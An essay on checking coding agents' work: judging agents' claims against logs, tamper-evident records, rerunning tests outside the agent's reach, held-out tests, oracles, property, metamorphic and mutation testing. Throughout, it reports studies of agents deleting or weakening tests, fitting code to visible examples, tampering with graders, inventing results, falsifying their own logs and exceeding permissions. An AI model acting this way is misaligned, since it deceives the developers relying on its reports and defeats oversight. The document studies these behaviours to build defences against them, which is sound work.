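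Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. At that rate, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test sessions were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. If nearly half of a set is false, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the set can't catch much more than a fifth of the false cases. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, where the best AUROC was 0.54. Every session in that test was a failure, and the agent had admitted some of the failures but not others. A perfect judge asked whether the task was complete would have marked every session incomplete and scored about 0.5.

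The tau2-bench result is still valid, but it concerns older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its judges also had to decide whether a whole session succeeded, while FaithDetector compares one claim with one piece of evidence. The agent's account has more chances to influence a judge that is assessing a whole session.

The best argument for mechanical checks is that they can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, compared programs that inspect the application's state and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The programs agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the model judge on 95. The judge saw only part of the evidence and had to infer the rest. But someone had to write the programs, and had to know in advance what a correct result looked like. An agent's report can contain almost any claim, and few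 people would write a script to check a claim about a feature such as infinite scroll.

Model judges are most useful for such claims, and human readers aren't obviously better. *AgentLens* (2026), which uses models to review coding sessions, describes human annotation of long logs as exhausting and error-prone. In informal trials, its developers had the impression that a model agreed with their annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is weak evidence, and *AgentLens* adds mechanical checks wherever they apply.

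Other results suggest how to divide the work of checking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with human annotators on 200 examples. The models agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but had difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions over a whole session. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models made substantial errors when checking detailed criteria for coding work, and that checking several criteria at once saved effort but reduced accuracy.

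It therefore seems best to establish the facts with scripts, then give them to a model and ask it about one claim at a time. Smyth and colleagues did something close to this in OverclaimBench. They gave the judge the agent's report and a script's list of unopened files, but not the log. A judge should also quote its evidence so that a script can check that the quotation is in the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cite passages from agents' records, and between 4% and 15% of the cited passages were not in those records.

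### True reports of faulty work

Even a perfect comparison shows only that the report agrees with the record. If the shop's agent wrote `total > 50` by mistake and reported exactly that, along with its two passing tests, the report would be true but the shipping rule would still be wrong. To find that error, someone has to examine the program or its tests.

### Who writes the log

The comparison also depends on a complete and accurate log, and harnesses sometimes omit events. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send only one, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all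 of these came from SWE-agent. The problem may therefore be uncommon in other harnesses, but a reader can't tell from a log that something is missing.

Careful readers often miss alterations to a record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, such as changing a failed test to a passing one. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

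An agent may also be able to change the log itself. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. Agents have sometimes falsified their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an incident at OpenAI, found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

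A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. It can't detect entries that were false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent an entry in each of 28 runs, and the chain passed verification every time. Zhao proves more generally that if an agent could take a forbidden action without leaving a trace in the records, no method of reading them could establish that it hadn't, because the records would look the same either way.

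The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes. Dai and colleagues kept one in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent ran, capturing the messages between the harness and the model and the programs that ran. They then checked the log against this record for missing events and for made-up ones, which appeared only in the log. Using rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones.

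Developers may already have access to a second record, the model provider's stored copy of every call, which in the same study matched the sandbox's record exactly. That copy shows which commands the model requested, but not what happened when they ran. A record of what happened has to come from the place where the commands run, and the agent must not be able to write to it or bypass it.

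## Rerunning the tests outside the agent's reach

A developer can check the claim that the tests pass without the agent's log, by rerunning the tests on a machine the agent cannot write to. The result then depends on the code the agent delivered and is unaffected by what the agent wrote about it. The check takes little extra work, since most projects already have a test suite and many run it automatically on every change.

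### The procedure

The developer starts from the agent's final commit, the version that would go into the product. They copy it into a fresh environment, usually a container (an isolated system built from fixed instructions), and install only the packages listed in the project's own files. The new environment therefore lacks any file the agent forgot to commit and any package it installed by hand.

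*AgentSWE* had coding agents build other agents, then froze each delivery and ran it in isolation on new cases. Of 270 runs of agents built from scratch, 157 produced no valid result, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed the problem. A model that reviewed the source code gave programs that later scored zero an average of 44.2 out of 100, and the others 45.8, excluding the weakest builder.

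Next, the developer restores the original test files and anything else that controls the test run, such as the runner's settings and shared helper code. The agent's new tests are added separately. The developer then runs the whole suite, because a patch that passes the tests for one task can still fail the project's other tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents through three successive changes to the same project, without letting them see the tests from earlier tasks. At most 24% of these sequences stayed fully resolved through all three changes. Failures in the earlier tests were a good predictor of trouble with the next task, while the structure of the code did not predict it at all.

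Finally, the developer compares the results with a run of the same suite on the code from before the change. Comparing tests by name is best, because if the agent added five tests and five old ones disappeared, both runs could end with "400 passed". Any test that has disappeared, newly fails or is newly skipped needs an explanation.

### Failing before and passing after

A new test is evidence for a change only if the old code fails it. Suppose the shop already had a `shipping_fee` function that charged 5 on every order. A test that checks for no fee on a total of 80 fails on the old function and passes on the new one. A test that checks for a fee of 5 on a total of 20 passes on both. The second test is still useful for confirming that small orders cost the same, but it would also have passed if the agent had done nothing.

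| Old code | New code | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change produced the behaviour that the test checks |
| Passes | Passes | The change left that behaviour intact |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or the request made the test out of date |
| Fails | Fails | The problem remains, or the test itself is faulty |
| Stops early on either | | Nothing yet |

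The last row is easy to get wrong. An old version of the code may need a package that the new environment lacks, or an error in a helper file may stop the runner before it reaches any test. If a script counts everything except a pass as a failure, it will record "failed before, passed after" for a test whose assertion never ran on the old code. The developer should check the output for the failed assertion.

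The same problem arises when the agent creates a new function. Every test of that function fails on the old code because there is nothing to call, so the failure shows only that the function is new. A temporary version that returns 5 for every order gives a better comparison, because it shows whether the test catches a wrong answer.

Agents can make this comparison while they work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that, across 18 models, those that more often wrote tests before the fix also more often had a test go from failing to passing. Anyone with both commits can also run the new tests on the old code later, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the agent to do it.

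### What restoring the tests prevents

An agent can get a passing run without doing the task by deleting a failing test, skipping it, or weakening its assertion until a wrong answer passes. It can also write code that fits only the examples in the tests, or interfere with the test run so that failures don't show. Restoring the original test files undoes any edits to them, and a fresh environment removes most kinds of interference. Neither helps against code that fits only the visible examples, because that code is part of the work the agent submits.

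In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour with tasks that no agent could complete honestly. They took existing coding tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. For the shop, the description would promise free shipping from 50 while a test expected a fee of 5 on an order of 80. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A correct solution fails the altered test, so any pass proves that the agent violated the specification, without anyone having to interpret what it did. For tasks from real projects, they kept an altered test only if both the developers' own fix and the unfixed code failed it.

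One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug fixes in Python projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%. These models date from 2025, but the comparison between defences is still useful. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing them, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Making the test files read-only, and undoing any edits before scoring, therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing for every model, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

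A pass on an impossible task doesn't always mean bad code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of these passes came from agents correcting the faulty test. The agents disobeyed an instruction, but some developers would have welcomed the correction.

### How often agents do this

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that an agent could complete honestly. Exploits included tampering with the checker, faking a required step and taking answers from files meant for the grader. The exploit rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually,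 but all 13 models had higher rates on the harder versions.

Thaman's grader ran outside the agent's sandbox and recomputed the expected results itself. In one task, an agent was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy, but it invented plausible figures instead. A checker that looked only at the answer's format accepted them, while the grader caught them by recomputing the results. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the grader and verified each step, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, down from 83.2%).

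The newest models in that comparison are also from 2025. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* evaluates eight later models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine contest problems with faulty tests. They hacked in 23.6% of runs, compared with close to zero on nine similar problems with sound tests. The 23.6% figure overstates the rate for models in general, because the study kept only models that had exceeded 8% in an initial screening.

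AI companies report improvement in their latest models, though their measures differ. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in the company's training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never went beyond its authorised target when it faced a difficult or impossible task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. That test measures whether an agent oversteps its permissions, which is related to tampering with tests but different from it.

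These results suggest that the cheating rate depends as much on the task as on the model. Agents cheat much more when the tests are wrong or when solving the task honestly takes a lot of work. One response is to give agents an alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the study of eight later models, a reporting tool combined with a written policy against gaming the tests reduced the rate from 23.6% to 5.3%, and the agents solved as many problems as before.

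### Tests the agent has not seen

A developer needs held-out tests to detect code that fits only the visible examples. For example, a test with a total of 60 would probably expose a `shipping_fee` function that handles only totals of 80 and 20.

*AgentSWE* (October 2026) shows how much lower an agent's work can score on unseen tests than on the tests it could run. In tasks that required building a new agent from scratch, the builder could test its work on two development cases, and the benchmark then scored the finished agent on six unseen ones. Eleven runs ended with a development score of at least 90 out of 100 but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In tasks that added features to existing agents, one submission scored 100 on the development cases and 28.3 on the unseen ones.

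Much of this gap may have causes other than fitting the code to the examples. Only one of the eleven high-scoring runs had the answers to its development cases written into the code. By design, the unseen cases covered requirements that the development cases left out, so an agent that did honest but incomplete work would also have scored badly. In addition, a language model graded most of these results.

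In a third group of tasks, builders tried to improve an existing agent's score on an established benchmark. This comparison is cleaner because the development and unseen cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the development cases but by only 1.8 on the unseen ones. In 14 of the 25 runs, the builder had fitted its agent to the cases it could see. On the PinchBench benchmark, one builder added instructions for the kinds of task it had seen, and its agent gained 59.4 points on the development cases but lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

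Held-out tests matter more for large jobs. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination without adding requirements beyond the specification. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size. When the reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the pass rate on held-out tests was at most 21 percentage points lower than on visible tests. Above 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points. Size is only a rough guide to the risk, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large programs divide easily into separate parts.

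Hiding every test would be a mistake, because agents use tests to find out what the developer wants. In *AgentSWE*, agents built to translate scientific PDFs scored zero when the builder had no development cases and an average of 34.3 when it had two. Adding two more cases made no difference. It is sensible to give the agent some examples and keep others back, replacing a held-out test once the agent has seen it fail.

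### Held-out tests, a model judge and a file check

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting reward hacking. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agents could edit both. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and recorded any change to the test files. They also asked several language models to read the problem and the final solution and judge whether the solution was legitimate. A person then reviewed the runs that any method had flagged.

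The held-out tests flagged 14 solutions that had passed all the visible tests. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and held-out test because the tests happened to use only inputs that the shortcuts could handle.

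The best judges did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as Gabor and colleagues could tell, missed no hacks. They concluded that held-out tests added little once they had a judge, and they didn't use those tests when evaluating further models. The evidence is thin, because the set used to compare judges had only 12 confirmed hacks and people did not review every solution that all the methods had passed.

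The file check flagged only Gemini CLI, which had edited the test script in one run and, in several others, deleted it after its solution passed. All of these solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to the model's training to clean up after itself.

The judge's advantage may not carry over to ordinary software. A contest solution is a single short file with a precise specification. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in their impossible tasks, the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

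In this comparison, Gabor and colleagues asked only whether an agent had cheated, so they counted the four honest solutions that failed a held-out test as false alarms. A developer usually wants to know whether the feature works, and would count them as four bugs found. A judge that correctly called those solutions legitimate would not reveal the bugs. Held-out tests also cost less to run than a model, and text planted in the code to persuade a judge doesn't affect their results. It therefore makes sense to use held-out tests to find wrong answers, and a judge to find code that reaches correct answers by cheating.

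### When a rerun gives the wrong answer

A legitimate change to a test can look like tampering. If the shop used to charge 5 on every order, an old test may expect a fee of 5 on a total of 80. An agent that adds free shipping has to change that test, and a developer who restores the old version will see correct code fail. Agents often change tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Even where a rule forbids editing tests, an edit is weak evidence that the code is wrong. In the study of eight later models, agents edited a test file in 95 runs across the four main conditions, and 70 of those runs ended with a correct solution. A script can list every test that the agent changed or removed, but a person has to decide whether the request justified each change.

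Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. They may depend on timing, the network or the order in which the tests run. Even rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, about 63% of complete runs will contain at least one failure unrelated to the change. Flakiness can also create false evidence of success. A test that fails half the time on any version will fail before the change and pass after it in a quarter of comparisons.

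The usual remedy is to run the tests several times on both versions and compare how often each test fails. Rerunning only the new version until it passes is risky, because the agent may have introduced an intermittent fault. A test that is unstable on both versions can't be used to judge the agent's work until someone repairs it.

Held-out tests can also be wrong. Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, although the problems came from an established benchmark. The study of eight later models took its nine faulty problems from *EvilGenie*. Two of the faults appeared only in the held-out tests, so an agent could detect them only by working out the right answers itself. When a held-out test fails, the developer should check the expected answer against the requirement before blaming the code.

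Even when the tests are sound and stable, a clean rerun won't reveal a fault that they don't check for, such as `total > 50` in place of `total >= 50`. The tests that agents write are often too weak to help, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes many that still pass when someone deliberately breaks the code.

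## Where the expected result comes from

Every test contains a decision about the right answer. In the shop's tests, someone decided that an order of 80 should ship free, and rerunning them on a clean machine only compares the output with that decision again. Testers call whatever determines whether an output is right an *oracle*. For shipping fees, anyone who has read the rule can act as one. The *oracle problem* is that for many other programs, nobody knows the right output or finding it would take too much work.

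In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable. They include programs that people write because they don't know the answer. Suppose an agent writes a program to find the shortest delivery route through 60 addresses. A developer can easily check that a route visits every address, but checking that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a function D that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, or sometimes gives no verdict. It compares D with a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a) for every behaviour a, so it never accepts a wrong one. D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so it never rejects a right one. In general, an oracle can't be both sound and complete.

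### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where the verdict comes from. A *specified* oracle checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent tested cronie, which runs scheduled jobs. The agent turned the manual's rules into a 92-line Python model and compared the model's scheduled times with cronie's. For a job that should run every second day from Sunday, cronie wrongly included midnight on Monday.

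A *derived* oracle gets the expected result from other material, such as documentation, another run or an earlier version of the program. The agent's tests also checked that cronie treats a line starting with `@weekly` like one starting with `0 0 * * 0`, because the two mean the same thing according to the manual. Rerunning a project's old tests after an agent has tidied the code also relies on a derived oracle, and assumes that the old version was right.

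An *implicit* oracle relies on the general knowledge that some behaviour, such as a crash, is nearly always wrong. The same agent crashed the compiler Clang by combining a particular function attribute with a particular type of number. Recognising a crash doesn't require knowing what the program is for, but most faults don't cause one. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported in ten programs, only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the rest were wrong results.

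When no other oracle is available, a *human* decides. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent reported that a date library's `easter()` function sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that they intended this because the function supports different calendar systems, but they agreed it was confusing. Some developers want a person to judge all agent-written code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who assumes that code doesn't work until they have watched it do the right thing themselves.

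### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Suppose the agent working on the shop misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50". It writes the function and two tests from that reading:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_at_the_limit():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 5

def test_over_the_limit():
    assert shipping_fee(51) == 0
```

Both tests pass, and together they execute every line. The agent also tested a total of exactly 50, the limit, as a careful reviewer would ask. But its expected answer there is wrong in the same way as the code. If a developer later corrects the function, `test_at_the_limit` will fail even though the new code is right.

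Code and tests from one agent aren't independent at all. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, relate this to an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that even independently developed versions of a program tend to fail together.

An agent can also produce a circular test without misreading anything. If it runs the function, sees 5 and copies 5 into the assertion, the test confirms whatever the code does. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests do this. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and wrote tests for the changed lines. It never saw the correct version. The researchers then ran each test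 on both the faulty and the correct code. Pooling their three projects gives:

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | Share of 16,416 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 15% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 4% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 52% |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong on both versions | 29% |

In one case, a planted fault in the scientific library SciPy made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test asserting that it should. Test-generation tools normally keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the 4% that revealed a fault and kept the 15% that enforced one.

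Charoosaei and colleagues also tracked the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end. The faults were artificial, and the model had no description of what each change was for. An agent given the developer's request has a better source for the expected result, provided it reads the request correctly.

Expected results can also come from a model's memory. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, altered short programs and asked models to write tests for the altered versions. One program counted the different strings in its input, and the altered version ignored the last string. Given only the altered version, GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10 for ten different strings, but the program printed 9. Across eight models, about a fifth of the tests for altered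 programs failed, and more than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original programs.

Haroon and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand the code, because they had defined the altered version as correct. If the alteration had been a bug, the same test would have caught it. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether the alteration is correct or a bug.

Several studies suggest that an agent's tests are weak evidence about its own work. The system in *TDD-Agent* (2026) writes tests and then revises its code and tests together. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's held-out ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models that reviewed finished code without running hidden tests were right about its correctness only 53% of the time. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend a feature in several stages. After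 a stage failed the hidden tests, the agents did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed.

An outside verdict helps even when it contains very little information. In *BOBA*, agents on average completed 51% of projects made up of 20 successive requests. This rose to 59% when agents could make one repair after each failed request, told only that verification had failed.

A developer can also have someone derive the expected results from the request before looking at the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) tested this approach with five models on ten bugs from a Java library. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with what the program did, though Ma describes the study as a preliminary pilot.

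For each of three services, Sion and April gave the specification to a second agent in a fresh session. The second agent caught more of the 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did, and it rarely expected a wrong result. It didn't catch more when it used a model from another company. The builder's programs were correct before the researchers planted the faults, so the benefit came from testing cases that the builder had not thought of. Whether a fresh agent would also avoid the builder's misreadings is still largely unknown.

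### The flush that never happened

Even a test written by a project's own developers can accept the wrong behaviour. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined agents' repairs to Django, a Python web framework. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and a *flush* sends on whatever is waiting. Django's commands print through a wrapper around the real output, but calling the wrapper's `flush()` did not flush the real output. The agents had to fix this.

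Django's test replaces the real output with a mock that records flushes. It writes "Working...", calls `flush()`, writes "OK", and then asserts that the mock has recorded a flush. The assertion doesn't check when the flush happened or what caused it.

An agent running the model Devstral Small 2 gave the wrapper a `flush()` that forwards the call to the real output. An agent running Qwen3-Coder left `flush()` as it was and made every write trigger a flush. Both patches passed, and both agents reported a fix.

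| Version | Django's test | Does calling `flush()` work? | Can it write to outputs that have no flush? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | No | Yes |
| Django's own fix | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | No |

With Qwen's patch, writing "Working..." and "OK" triggered the flushes that satisfied the assertion. The explicit call between them still did nothing. The patch also caused an error when writing to an output with no flush function, which used to work.

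For either patch, the test fails on the original code, passes on the patched code and passes on Django's own fix. No analysis of those three results could have distinguished the working patch from the bad one. A clean rerun couldn't have done so either, nor could checking that the test failed before the change and passed after it.

Gao distinguished between the patches by changing what the test observes. The new test writes some text, clears the mock's record, calls `flush()`, and checks that a flush reaches the mock before the call returns. Devstral's patch passes and Qwen's fails.

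Even a test that clears the record first can pass for the wrong reason if it checks the record too late. Gao found that with a good patch, the original test passes even without its `flush()` line, probably because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it at the end and the mock records that flush too. A test of an action therefore needs to check that the effect came from that action.

This is a single issue, and the agents used fairly small open models. Gao doesn't estimate how often such patches occur.

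### Properties instead of answers

A developer who can't state the right output for every input may still know a property that the output must satisfy. *Property-based testing* checks such a property on many generated inputs. For a program f, the aim is to establish that the property P(x, f(x)) holds for every valid input x. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test samples them.

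The author writes a generator, which draws valid inputs, and an assertion that checks the property. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, runs the test on 100 inputs by default. If one fails, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the fault easier to understand. For the shop, a property test could look like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=999))
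def test_only_two_fees(total):
    assert shipping_fee(total) in (0, 5)
```

The line starting with `@given` draws whole-number totals from 0 to 999. The test would catch a function that returned a negative fee or no fee, but not the mistake with `total > 50` or a function that charged everyone 5. In Barr and colleagues' terms, this property is complete but not sound.

A stricter property requires the fee to be 0 exactly when the total is at least 50. But this restates the rule, so an agent that has misread the rule will probably repeat the mistake in the property. Random sampling can also miss the bug, because the faulty function is wrong only for a total of 50, and 100 random draws from 1,000 equally likely totals would include 50 less than 10% of the time. The author should make the generator favour values near the limit, or test 50 separately.

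Properties are more useful when an answer is easier to check than to compute. For example, the output of a sorting function should be in order. Naziri and colleagues point out that a function that drops some elements can still pass this check. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same elements as the input, including repeats, catches this error. The two conditions together define sorting, so nobody has to work out the answer for any particular list.

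Agents can find real bugs this way. Maaz and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran tests and reported the failures it judged to be bugs. In NumPy, a numerical library, it tested whether a distribution that should produce only positive values ever produced negative ones. Rounding errors sometimes caused this, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. In another package, a function that split a dictionary into chunks kept returning the first chunk. The agent found this by checking whether the chunks recombined into the original dictionary.

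The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 56% of those 50 valid. At that rate, each valid bug cost about $10 in model fees. Many of the others were false alarms, partly because the agent can't tell a mistake from a deliberate design choice, as with `easter()`.

Naziri and colleagues used the same agent design with the newer Claude Opus 5, mostly on harder targets such as compilers and databases. They judged nine of 30 randomly chosen test failures to be real faults. In a larger search, a model filtered out likely false alarms, and the researchers read every remaining candidate before reporting it. They sent 180 reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109, including 65 for faults that nobody had reported before, and had rejected three. Most of the rest were awaiting a response.

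These results may not carry over to an agent that checks its own new feature. In Naziri and colleagues' study, the program's documentation stated 78% of the properties, so the agent usually had an outside source for the expected behaviour. An agent that has just built a feature from a one-line request has no such source.

Some properties are also hard to observe. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a timetable file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't show how it has read a line. To find out, the agent placed 1,000 settings, the maximum, before the line. If cronie then reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

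### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic testing* runs a program more than once and checks how the outputs relate. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes eˣ. A tester who doesn't know the value of e^0.3 can still check the program, because e^a × e^(−a) = 1 for every a. The tester runs p(0.3) and p(−0.3) and checks that the outputs multiply to 1, allowing for rounding. If they don't, at least one output is wrong, though the test doesn't identify which.

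In the shop, a larger order should never cost more to ship than a smaller one, so `shipping_fee(total + 1)` should be no greater than `shipping_fee(total)` for every total. This check catches an agent that has reversed the comparison and given free shipping to small orders. It misses `total > 50`, because the fee still never rises as the total grows, even though it drops at 51 instead of 50.

Like other properties, a relation can be too weak to catch a wrong program. A program that returned 1 for every input would pass the test for eˣ, and so would one that computed 2ˣ. Also checking a known value, such as p(1) ≈ 2.718, rules out both.

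Agents use such relations regularly. In about 21% of the tests that Naziri and colleagues' agent wrote, a relation was the main check. Relations are particularly useful for testing software that runs language models, because a response has no single correct value. For example, the agent tested that a response stayed the same whether the software sent it all at once or piece by piece.

### Proof against a formal specification

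Tests sample a program's inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. The author first writes the requirement as a *formal specification*, a statement in precise logic. For the shop, it says that for every whole number t ≥ 0:

- if t ≥ 50, then `shipping_fee(t)` = 0
- if t < 50, then `shipping_fee(t)` = 5

The proof has one case for each branch of the code. If t ≥ 50, the correct function takes its first branch and returns 0. Otherwise it returns 5. Every whole number falls into one of these cases, so the function meets the specification. If the code tests `total > 50` instead, the proof fails at t = 50, where the specification requires 0 but the code returns 5. A proof checker such as Lean can verify each step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning.

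They do have to trust the specification. If the agent repeats t > 50 and t ≤ 50 in the specification, it can prove the faulty function correct. If it specifies only that the fee is 0 or 5, it can prove that a function charging everyone 5 is correct too.

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses proof to find tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions, before a coding agent starts work. One agent writes a specification in Lean from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean and must not fix them. The system then tries to prove that the specification fails at least one test. If it succeeds, any program that meets the specification will fail that test too. A person still has to decide whether the specification or the test is wrong, since the first agent may have misread the description.

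Sion and April describe more generally what a proof about a program does not establish. Let R be what people want, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment, and P the program. P must satisfy S, and S and W together must guarantee R. The proof establishes only that P satisfies S, not that S and W guarantee R.

In the shop, one assumption is that totals are whole numbers, which makes a function that tests `total > 49` provably correct. If the shop later introduces prices with cents, an order of 49.50 will ship free. The proof will still be valid, but only for whole-number totals.

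Sion and April therefore propose that a person approve a short list of guarantees, along with a list of unresolved questions, before the agent writes any code. Their study did not test this part of the proposal. Their example is a service that stores private documents. One guarantee is that no user can retrieve another user's documents, and the open question listed beside it is whether an administrator may read them all.

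## Mutation testing: whether the tests would notice a fault

An agent's tests can all pass and still be too weak to detect a mistake. *Mutation testing* checks for this by planting small faults in copies of the program and running the tests on each copy. Tests that pass on a faulty copy would also have missed that fault if the agent had made it by accident.

### The procedure

Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. A tool usually creates mutants by simple rules, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or changing a number by 1. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills *survives*. The procedure has five steps:

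1. Run the whole suite on the original program and confirm that it passes.
2. Generate mutants, each with one change, and discard any that don't compile.
3. Run the suite on every remaining mutant.
4. Count the mutants that at least one test killed.
5. Inspect the survivors.

Some survivors reveal a fault that the tests can't detect, and the developer can write a test for it. Others are *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. The score leaves these out:

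mutation score = killed / (generated − equivalent)

The suite has to pass reliably as well as once, because a flaky test that fails by chance will appear to kill a mutant.

### Five mutants of the shipping rule

Suppose the agent wrote `shipping_fee` correctly, so that it charges 5 for totals below 50 and nothing for totals of 50 or more, and tested it with totals of 100 and 10. The table shows what five mutants return for those totals and for 50, which the agent did not test.

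| Change | Total 100 (should be 0) | Total 10 (should be 5) | Total 50 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | 0 | 5 | 5, wrong |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total >= 51` | 0 | 5 | 5, wrong |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1, wrong | 5 | 1, wrong |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 0 | 6, wrong | 0 |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total < 50` | 5, wrong | 0, wrong | 5, wrong |

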